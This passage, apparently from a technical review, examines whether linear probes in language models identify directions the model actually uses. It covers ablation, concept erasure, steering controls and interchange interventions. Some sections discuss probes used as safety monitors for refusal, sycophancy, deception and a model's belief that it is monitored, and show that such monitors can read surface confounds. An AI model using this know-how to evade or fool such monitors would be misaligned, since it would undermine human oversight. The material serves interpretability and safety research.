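A probe could find phrase boundaries quite well, yet removing that information from the last layer did not hurt word prediction. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and edited earlier layers, removing phrase boundaries did some damage in the middle of the network. Across the six properties, probe accuracy at the last layer had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085), although six points are too few to establish much either way.

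Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT relies on grammatical dependencies, but their control undermines the test. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, both removals gave 4.7% accuracy.

They also tested whether later layers rebuild a removed property. After removing coarse part of speech from one layer, they trained new probes on the layers above it. These probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after edits to any of the first seven layers, so later layers had largely restored the property. The probes lost 17 to 46 points after edits in the second part of the network.

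INLP removes many directions because each classifier finds only some of the information about the label. *LEACE* shows how few directions need to be removed. Linear probes fail when the class means are equal, so a linear edit makes them fail exactly when it maps the difference between the class means to zero. For two classes, ablating the difference-of-means direction does this, but ablating a logistic regression direction generally doesn't, because the two directions differ.

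Among the edits that work, LEACE makes the one that changes the activations least. With two classes it comes to

h′ = h − [f·(h − μ) / (f·δ)] δ

where δ is the difference of class means, f is the Fisher discriminant and μ is the overall mean. It measures the concept along f, where the classes separate best, and subtracts it along δ. Because it measures from the overall mean instead of from zero, it avoids the unwanted push.

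The conclusion depends on the removal method. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, its method, also called LEACE, removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP removed 360 dimensions, still left part of speech partly readable, and did the most damage at layer 6. If LEACE is the cleaner edit, a researcher using only INLP would have named the wrong layer.

To keep later layers from rebuilding an erased concept, the paper introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at each layer in turn, fitting each new eraser to the activations produced by the earlier edits. Scrubbing part of speech from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, worse than predicting from word frequencies alone (2.90).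 So LLaMA depends on linearly readable part of speech, but the cruder eraser would have greatly exaggerated how much.

### The necessity check

Safety researchers have more often relied on steering. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, argues that this leaves out the important test. Its sole author used each probe direction to detect refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steered against the behaviour, and "silenced" the direction by ablating it. The post reports four model families, but its results table names only three.

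In the working cases, detection had an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data. Steering worked throughout, and larger pushes produced larger effects. Ablation often failed, depending on how the probe was fitted.

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
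| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed (this probe's AUROC was 0.49) | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The most striking result is from Gemma-2, where removing the supposed refusal direction made the model refuse slightly more. The post attributes this to the covariance of the activations. If requests also vary a lot in formality, for example, and formality differs between the classes, the difference of means combines a direction that causes refusal with one that is only correlated with it.

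The remedy was to find the direction along which activations vary most within a class, project it out, and compute the difference of means again. The post calls this whitening, although it removes only one direction. On Gemma-2, ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas ablating the old one had raised them by 3.

According to the post, ablating the original direction deletes the confound and leaves the causal part mostly intact. This can be true of individual requests but not of the class averages, because ablating an exact difference of means makes the averages equal in every coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate stores formality, the confound, and the second stores harm. The average harmful request is at (6, 2) and the average harmless one is at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (6, 2). Ablating it leaves both averages at (0, 0), which removes the difference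 in harm as well as in formality. But a harmful request with no formality, at (0, 2), moves only to (−0.6, 1.8) and keeps nine tenths of its harm signal. The post's explanation therefore works best if the prompts in the behaviour test have less of the confound than the prompts used to fit the probe.

The post proposes a rule for choosing the direction in advance. Researchers ablate the original difference of means if its cosine with the whitened version is at least 0.80, and the whitened version otherwise. They then compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour. If the interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero, they accept the ablated direction as one the model uses. Otherwise, they raise an alarm. The author would repeat this procedure at every training checkpoint, citing a remark in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the causal effects of individual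 features often changed during post-training.

Whitening removes the component of the difference of means that lies along the noisiest direction, and that component's share of the difference's squared length is 1 minus the squared cosine.

| Case | Cosine | Share along the noisiest direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | 99% |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | 71% |
| Cutoff | 0.80 | 36% |
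| Llama-3, refusal | 0.92 or more | 15% or less |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | 0% |

The noisiest direction isn't always a confound. Some harmful requests are more harmful than others, so the concept itself might vary widely within a class, and whitening would then discard the direction the researcher is looking for. The post describes whitening as lossy for refusal in Llama-3.

The rule found a working direction in all 17 cases where the author says one exists and raised an alarm in the other five. However, the author chose the cutoff after seeing these 22 cases. None had a cosine between 0.55 and 0.92, so any cutoff in that range would have done equally well. The author is least confident that the cutoff would transfer to features other than refusal and sycophancy. The finding that steering can work where ablation fails doesn't depend on the cutoff, but it also comes from one researcher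 and a handful of models.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

The post also infers that if ablating w leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model wasn't using w. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the same inference fails for the concept the probe reads. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The behaviour collapses if later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. The layer still holds y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the behaviour depends on y.

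This objection applies mainly to directions from logistic regression. The difference of means in the example is (1, 1), and ablating that direction reduces the difference to (0, 0).

Jiang trained small models on three tasks that require keeping track of a state: whether a string has an odd number of ones, the result of a series of permutations, and how deeply brackets are nested. When he ablated a logistic probe's direction and fitted a new probe, probe accuracy recovered in every case he checked. In one model, it was 0.987 with the original probe and 0.988 with the new one. On the bracket task, the same ablation reduced a transformer's task accuracy by almost a third, even though the new probe predicted the depth perfectly.

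He then used INLP to remove directions until no linear probe beat chance, or until 100 of the 128 were gone. On the parity and permutation tasks, ablating one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. The models had therefore depended on the information, even though ablating one direction had little effect.

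The remaining combination, a Mamba model on parity, lost 46% on average, but results varied greatly between training runs. In one run, the model still solved the task after the removal of 23 directions had reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance. This is good evidence that the model in that run did not use linearly readable parity at that layer.

The bracket task shows the limits of the method. Removing 100 random directions lowered accuracy on it by 31% to 64%, so the fairer comparison is at 32 directions, where removing the probe's subspace lowered the transformer's accuracy by 83% and removing a random one lowered it by 4%. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance within the budget of 256 directions. Removal still eliminated most of those models' accuracy on parity, but it did not fully erase the target.

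Jiang describes two faults that can produce a false null result. Researchers often rescale each coordinate before fitting a probe and then convert the weights back, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model on parity, activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Ablating that direction reduced performance by 0.02%, while removing the subspace eliminated almost all of it. Some software also edits a different tensor from the one it returns for reading, so the probe and the ablation may apply to different activations.

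The layer where a probe is most accurate can also be the wrong place to test whether the model uses the probe's direction. In a fine-tuned Pythia model tested on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Did the edit do what it was meant to do?

An edit can leave the target property partly in place or damage other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both faults with validation probes trained on separate data where the properties are independent. In its example of subject–verb agreement, "the boy with the keys … the door", the verb should depend on whether "boy" is singular, not on whether "keys" is.

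The measures use total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

completeness = 1 − TV(after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before)/m

Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the target property is to the intended output after the edit. If the edit should turn singular into plural, the intended probability of plural is 1, so completeness is the probability the probe assigns to plural. If the edit should remove number altogether, the intended probability is 0.5 for each, and doubling the distance from 0.5 keeps the measure between 0 and 1. For example, if the probe still assigns singular a probability of 0.8, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

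Selectivity measures how little an edit changes the probabilities for another property. It is 1 minus the ratio of the actual shift to the largest shift possible. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores low even though it is perfectly selective.

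On BERT's last layer, at each method's best setting, the results were:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (pushes number to the other value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear push against a probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (removes number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes number) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so their results differ because AlterRep changes a property and INLP deletes it. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion produces activations unlike any the model or the probe has processed, since every English noun is singular or plural. Interchange interventions avoid that problem by copying activations from another real input.

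The removal scores are low partly because of how completeness is measured. If a validation probe assigns 90% probability to "singular" for every edited sentence, its output carries no information about number, yet completeness is only 0.2. An ablation study should report results from both a refitted probe, which tests whether information remains, and a fixed validation probe, which tests whether a classifier trained on unedited activations gives the intended output on edited ones.

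In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) intervene without a probe by pushing along the gradient of the model's own logit margin. At the last layer, this gradient is the vector u, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. On the agreement sentences with Llama-3-8B, this method had a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. The gain came entirely from higher selectivity (0.81 against 0.65), as completeness was slightly lower (0.94 against 0.95). On one set of filler–gap sentences, however, the margin method scored 0.63 and FGSM scored 0.96.

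At the last layer, pushing along u must change the output, so its success is no evidence that the model uses grammatical number. The push is still a useful benchmark, because Khorasani and colleagues prove that no push of the same length can raise the margin more. A push of that length along a probe direction w achieves a fraction of this maximum equal to the cosine between w and u, so a researcher can report how close a steering result comes to the maximum.

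### Controls for a steering claim

In middle layers no such exact yardstick exists, and researchers compare the probe direction with other directions instead. A steering claim needs at least three matched controls, all with pushes of the same length:

- a random direction, to test whether any disturbance of that size changes the behaviour;
- a direction at right angles to w, to test whether the effect is specific to w;
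- w itself at the wrong layer, to test whether the effect depends on where the probe reads it.

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, so the random and orthogonal controls are almost the same test. Activations may also hardly vary along either direction. For ablation, Jiang added a more demanding control, using random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's. Removing these lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%.

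Comparing w with one random direction isn't enough, because the effects of random directions vary. Suppose steering along w changes refusals by 10 points, while random directions change them by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The effect of w is then only 1.6 standard deviations above the random average. Noël found that his random-label and random-direction controls differed more in spread than in average, so he standardises each control by its own spread.

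*Prune to Probe* (2026) is stricter. It rejects any case where random edits change the output substantially, even if the chosen edit changes it much more, on the grounds that such a model is sensitive to disturbance in general.

In experiments with controls, editing the directions found by some very accurate probes doesn't have the intended effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on one part of BAGEL, a model that handles text and images, reached an accuracy of at least 0.999. But editing one direction or several didn't produce the spatially selective effect the researchers were looking for.

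### SIEVE

Another LessWrong post, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, combines these checks into a scheme called SIEVE (Safety Indicator Evidence Validation Engine). It describes a probe trained to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored, which had an AUROC of 1.00. The probe had been detecting a tag in the prompt that marked the user as being on the free tier. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88.

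Steering along the probe's direction changed the behaviour no more than steering along a random one, and removing the probe's direction had no effect either. But the behaviour almost never occurred, so there was little to change, and the author calls the causal result inconclusive.

The rarity of the behaviour also made it harder to check the reliability of the two AI judges that scored it. They agreed about 99% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. For example, if one judge marks the behaviour absent in all 100 outputs and the other marks it absent in 99, they agree on 99%. Marking outputs at those rates would produce 99% agreement by chance, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 0. SIEVE therefore interprets kappa alongside raw agreement and the balance of the classes.

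SIEVE labels a direction "necessary" if ablating it reduces the behaviour more than ablating a random direction does, and "not necessary" if the behaviour persists. It gives a separate verdict on decodability and steering.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not decodable | The probe doesn't beat chance |
| Surface confounded | A classifier that sees only the text does as well |
| Intervention ineffective | The push never changed the model's internal state |
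| Not causally sufficient | Steering does no more than the matched controls |
| Causally sufficient | Steering beats every control, and stronger pushes have larger effects |
| Insufficient protocol | The experiment was too incomplete for any other verdict |

Each instrument must first pass its own test. For example, the probe must beat every text baseline by at least 0.02 on held-out data, and the judges must reach a kappa of at least 0.4. A null result from steering counts only if each group has at least 20 prompts, which is too few. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, 20 prompts per group give a 95% interval of roughly ±31 points for the difference between groups, so a probe could be labelled "not causally sufficient" despite a large effect.

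As a positive control, the author ran SIEVE on the well-known refusal direction. The probe had an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.59 for the text. Ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction changed it by only 0.02, so the refusal direction passed the test for necessity. Adding it raised the refusal rate to 0.98 and beat every control by at least 34 points. Subtracting it changed the rate by 18 points, but an orthogonal direction changed it by 17. SIEVE requires a direction to beat the controls both when added and when subtracted, so this one did not earn the label "causally sufficient". The author concedes that the rule may be miscalibrated. None of the three probes in the post earned the label, so the post doesn't show whether a real signal could.

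The third audit used only published material, on deception probes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The probes beat the text baseline on a dataset not used to tune them. But Apollo had not published any test of whether steering along a probe's direction changes the model's behaviour, so the verdict was "insufficient protocol". The verdict means that evidence for a causal claim is missing, and it doesn't count against the probes as detectors.

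## Testing use by swapping activations and splitting the probe into parts

Steering and ablation can both leave a model with activations that no real input produces. An interchange intervention lowers that risk by copying in part of the activation that a second input produces. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces the method to work that Geiger and colleagues began in 2021.

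Take a probe for the year in which a person was born. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base prompt about someone born in the 1920s, and save the activation at the probe's layer and token.
2. Run it on a source prompt about someone born in the 1980s, and save the same activation.
3. Scale the probe direction to length 1, call it v, and replace the base activation's coordinate along v with the source's.
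4. Let the later layers run on the edited activation, and check whether the model now gives a birth year in the 1980s.

In symbols, step 3 is

h′ = h(base) + [v·h(source) − v·h(base)] v

Step 3 guarantees that the probe gives the base prompt the source's score after the swap, so only the output can show whether the model also uses that coordinate. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the share of cases where the output matches the prediction of a hypothesised algorithm.

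The two inputs determine the size of a swap, so unlike steering, it has no strength to tune. The edit is therefore tiny along a direction where activations hardly vary.

### Searching for the direction that passes

Swapping single neurons works only if the model represents a concept in particular neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that concepts are often spread over many overlapping directions, which distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find. DAS rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces the first k coordinates of the base activations with those of the source, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the model's weights frozen, until the outputs after a swap match those expected if the concept's value had been swapped. For k = 1, this amounts to learning one unit vector v.

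A probe is trained to predict labels without using the model's output, while DAS is fitted to that output without optimising how well the label can be read along v. Comparing the two on the same activations shows how far a probe's direction is from one that controls behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict a number.

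They used two models. The first was a four-layer transformer from earlier work, trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state. The researchers could calculate these probabilities exactly, along with the output that should follow from any change in them. The second model was Llama-2-7B, given prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". In Llama, they swapped one coordinate at layer 8 and measured the average decade, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next digit.

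For each model they fitted probes with ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises only prediction error, and with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They tried a range of values for λ and kept the probe whose interventions worked best.

| Model and method | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
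|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, OLS | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(Errors are mean squared errors. For the small transformer, whose beliefs span a plane, the angles and variances describe planes instead of single directions.)

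The OLS probes predicted best, but intervening along them did almost nothing. On Llama, the error without any intervention is 13.7. Intervening along the ridge probes roughly halved it. Even DAS left a typical error of about two and a half decades, so none of these methods found a direction that fully controls the model's answer.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

The reason shows up in the formula for the weights. Describe the activations by their principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other whose coordinates are uncorrelated. With n examples, the probe's weight on one component is

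weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

and OLS sets λ to 0. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1. The model uses a component with variance 4, whose covariance with the target is 1. Another component has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and nothing to do with the target. In a sample of 8,000, its covariance will still typically be about 0.01/√8000, or 0.00011, by chance.

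| Component | OLS weight | Ridge weight (λ = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Irrelevant and nearly constant | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

The OLS direction is now 77 degrees away from the component that the model uses. Its predictions are barely worse, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 adds almost nothing to the score. But a swap along the probe direction mostly changes that useless coordinate. A real activation has thousands of components, so this has many chances to happen.

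On Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Testing on held-out prompts would have revealed the problem, since the OLS error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge error hardly changed. For the small transformer, held-out testing would have wrongly favored OLS, which predicted held-out sequences about ten times as accurately as ridge but had no effect on the output. Sampling noise can't explain the main result for that model, because the researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They don't explain why the quiet components have any covariance with the target.

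To test whether components that are useless individually could be useful together, Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues confined DAS to the 100 components with the most OLS weight on Llama. They found no direction that changed the output, but those components held only 35% of the squared weight. In the small transformer, seven components held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and DAS found no such direction there either.

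These results depend on the size of the edit. On Llama, activations vary much more along the ridge direction than along the OLS direction, so a typical swap along the ridge direction is more than 13 times as large. A large enough edit along the OLS direction might well change the model's answer. The experiment shows only that differences of the size that occur naturally along that direction don't change it.

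The chosen Llama direction gave little weight to a component with a variance of 25,570, so ridge doesn't simply favour the components that vary most. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the label, which for a yes-or-no label gives the difference of class means. Too large a penalty made the Llama interventions worse again, so neither prediction error nor variance is enough to choose λ. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by intervention. Their evidence comes from one language model, and their theory doesn't cover logistic regression, which most safety probes use.

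### Splitting the probe

Intervening along a whole probe direction gives a single result for all its components. Two studies instead divide those components by whether the model's output also depends on them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, with the model judging factual statements as true or false under an instruction to deceive. It ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe direction and then by how strongly the True/False logit margin responded to small changes in them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

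Ablating 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and ablating random features changed it on 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own reading, changing it by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features.

The 27% figure is favourable. Over five resamples of the data, removing shared features changed 10.5% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 5.9%. Ranking features on half the data and testing on the other half gave 12.2% and 8.5%. The larger effect of the shared features is also unsurprising, because the second ranking selected them for their effect on the margin. The more useful finding is that much of the probe's weight lies on features whose removal changes the probe's reading but not most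 answers. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from True to False, regardless of the facts.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, divide the computation that leads up to the probe. They replace each MLP with an approximation made of sparse features. Tracing normally shows which features contributed to the next token's logit, but they also trace which contributed to the probe's score. This gives two graphs for each prompt, and they then remove the features found in only one graph or in both.

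| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 41.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Probe graph only | 41.3 (0%) | 29.8 (25%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.11 (0%) |
| Output graph only | 101.8 (100%) | 41.8 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.09 (100%) |
| In both graphs | 36.5 (38%) | 2.9 (67%) | 0.67 (78%) | 0.08 (17%) |

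(Each cell gives the probe's score and, in brackets, how often the next token changed.)

The probe-only and output-only features separated cleanly for toxicity but not for truthfulness. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features sharply lowered the probe's score and never changed the next token, while removing the output-only features always changed the token and left the score alone. For truthfulness on Gemma, removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the tokens and lowered the score much less than removing the shared features did. On Llama, removing the probe-only features did not affect the truthfulness score, so there was essentially no probe-specific mechanism.

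The test also measures behaviour only by the next token. If a toxic quotation appears in a harassment report, the next token might be "removed" whether or not the model has registered the toxicity. The toxicity features could still matter three sentences later, or when a user asks whether the quotation is offensive. And since any next token depends on grammar and topic, deleting everything specific to the output graph should change it. So Palit and colleagues show that the toxicity probe reads something that isn't needed to predict the next token, but not that the model doesn't use it.

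### The same accuracy with and without a handle

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* compares two models in which probes did almost equally well. The probes had to distinguish a navigation task, in which the model judges whether a list of moves leads back to the start, from evaluating logical expressions. A probe on the whole activation was 100% accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B and at least 99.9% accurate in the part of BAGEL that handles image understanding.

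The researchers then ablated the direction between the average text representation and the average image representation. In Chameleon, doing this at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. In BAGEL's understanding path, as mentioned earlier, no such edit had a selective effect on navigation, whether it removed one direction or up to 32. (BAGEL's image-generation path did have a direction whose removal hurt navigation more than logic.)

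The match between the probes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two tasks use different words ("left" and "forward" in one, "True" and "and" in the other) and a probe on the whole activation could hardly fail. A probe restricted to the ablated direction was 100% accurate in Chameleon but 73% accurate in BAGEL, so an auditor who checked the restricted probe would have had some warning.

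Ablating the text–image direction at layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the model's score by 76 points on a task about coloured objects but did not lower it on a logic task. Yet the projection onto that direction distinguished navigation from logic only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions, so choosing directions by accuracy would have ruled this one out.

A behaviour may also depend on more than the probe's one direction. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) uses families of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but its probability for that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 as the area went from 10 to 80 square metres. In half of the 140 labelled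 families, the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65, the threshold for calling a family sensitive.

A linear probe predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, too close to distinguish the two with 135 families. Knocking out four attention heads at layer 16 cancelled the effect on a panel of 20 families, whereas random edits of the same size removed about 2% of it. Adding the probe direction to the activations of stable families made them more sensitive, but at twice the probe's scale only 37% crossed the threshold.

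Mishra and colleagues conclude that more than one direction carries the behaviour. They also found that probes for two kinds of irrelevant detail had nearly orthogonal directions (cosine 0.018). Their conclusion may be right, but both results could come from badly estimated directions. A probe fitted to 135 families in 3,584 dimensions will be very noisy, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can easily be nearly orthogonal. Swapping larger subspaces between sensitive and stable families would be a better test.

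### Many directions predict equally well

All of these cases come from one problem, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make precise in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) using equivalence classes. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. The evidence identifies a quantity only if that quantity is the same under every hypothesis in the class.

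Take again a layer that stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and let later layers read only the first copy. Every probe w = (a, b) with a + b = 1 gives exactly the right score. A swap between an input with y = 0 and one with y = 1 separates them:

| Probe | Accuracy | Activation after the swap | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 100% | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4 |
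| (0, 1) | 100% | (0, 1) | 0 |

More data of the same kind would not help choose between the probes, because they agree on every activation the model produces. The model and its coordinates are fixed here, so this freedom is different from the freedom to change coordinates in the linear-head equivalence theorem. Real activations allow even more freedom when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because adding any vector orthogonal to every example to w doesn't change any prediction on them.

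A concept may also occupy several dimensions. Joshi and colleagues point out that probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions, each capturing part of the concept. In Chameleon-7B, the text–image direction and a direction separating the two tasks were nearly orthogonal, and ablating either one at layer 5 could affect behaviour, so it would be a mistake to look for a single direction in use there.

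Interventions rule out some explanations but may leave more than one. A successful swap shows that changing one coordinate is enough to change the output, but changing another coordinate might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the method had established.

### When a swap misleads

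A swap can succeed along a direction the model never uses, which is the strongest reason for caution about swaps. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen in a tiny network. The network takes an input x and has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so in practice the output comes entirely from the third.

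Suppose we swap activations along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a source with x = 1 into a base with x = 0. The hidden state becomes (½, ½, 0) and the output becomes 1, the same output as swapping the third unit. The swap produces this output by carrying information about x from the first unit into the second, which is inactive on every real input. Judged by the output alone, v still appears to be the direction the model uses.

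Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues say their Llama swaps limit this risk because they copy only values that occur in the source. The toy network shows that some risk remains, because the value copied along v occurs naturally but a value of ½ in the second unit doesn't.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of v that can't affect the output and repeating the swap. In the toy network, this leaves (0, 1, 0). The activations for both inputs are zero along that direction, so the effect vanishes. An effect that mostly survives this check is evidence against the illusion. One can also check whether activations vary much less along the remaining part than along the removed part.

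Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects need not be illusions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes them as reading well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They argue in part that a faithful direction may itself overlap with dimensions that later layers ignore. In the toy network, for example, the input moves the hidden units along (1, 0, 1), so swapping along that direction is legitimate even though it includes the ignored first unit. An ignored component is therefore not enough to reject a direction. But this doesn't justify swapping along (1, 1, 0), whose effect depends on a unit that is zero on every real input.

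Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the dispute into a measurement by also swapping the whole activation. That swap involves no learning and transfers everything the model computed at that point. If the later layers are roughly linear, with the margin equal to u·h, and Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, the effects are

whole activation: u·Δ

one direction: (v·u)(v·Δ)

Let Δ = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation changes the margin by 1, and so does swapping only along Δ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and u changes it by 1.21, which is more than the whole swap because it leaves out the perpendicular direction, which would have contributed −0.21. If u is (0, 1) instead, the whole swap doesn't change the margin, but swapping along the halfway direction still changes it by 0.5, which is another example of the dormant-unit illusion.

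DAS tends to find these halfway directions when its training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. On a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a learned direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as swapping the whole activation. Changing only the objective, to target the whole swap's effect, removed most of these excesses. Elsewhere in the network, DAS sometimes found a direction that had an effect where the whole swap had none. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend reporting the two effects side by side, and not treating a learned direction's effect as evidence of use where the whole swap has no effect.

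This matters for *Pretty Linear Liars* because it trained its DAS direction on Llama to produce the source's decade, not whatever a whole swap at layer 8 would produce, so some of the direction's effect could be excess. The ridge result is safer, because ridge fitted its directions to labels and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen of them. An excess doesn't prove an illusion, though, because the comparison measures the size of an effect, not which variable a direction represents.

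More flexible searches have a worse problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map from activations to concepts can match any network to any algorithm, so passing the test with such a map is uninformative. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to be linear helps less than one might hope.

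With a rotation, a swap reads and writes along the same direction. With a general linear map, it can read along r and write along a different direction s, as long as r·s = 1. Suppose g and n are orthogonal unit vectors, where g stores the gender of a sentence's subject and n controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If r = g + 0.1n and s = 10n, then for two inputs that differ by 1 along g and not at all along n, the swap adds 10n to the activation, so a difference in gender alone causes a large steering push along n.

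The researchers trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation in Pythia-1b so that swapping in a woman for a man made the model favour a plural verb. English has no such rule, and there is no reason to think the model follows one. They then tried a more plausible target, the carried one in two-digit addition. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the more flexible map, swaps changed the tens digit as a carry should. Ablating the two dimensions the map had found left the model 98.8% accurate at addition, compared with 99.1% before and about the same after ablating random dimensions.

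That is good evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions to do addition, although other components may have compensated for the loss. The model may still represent the carry, perhaps nonlinearly.

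## Boundaries built by combining several probes

A single probe may be too noisy, detect only one form of a concept, or fail to detect a concept that depends on two properties at once. In these cases, developers can combine probes into an assembled boundary, a decision boundary computed by applying a rule to several separate estimates. They can average the probes' scores, apply a logical or arithmetic rule to them, or count an input as safe only if it satisfies several linear constraints. Each method needs an assumption that a single probe does not.

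### Averaging probes

Suppose k probes measure the same concept, and each score is the true value plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k², which comes to

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

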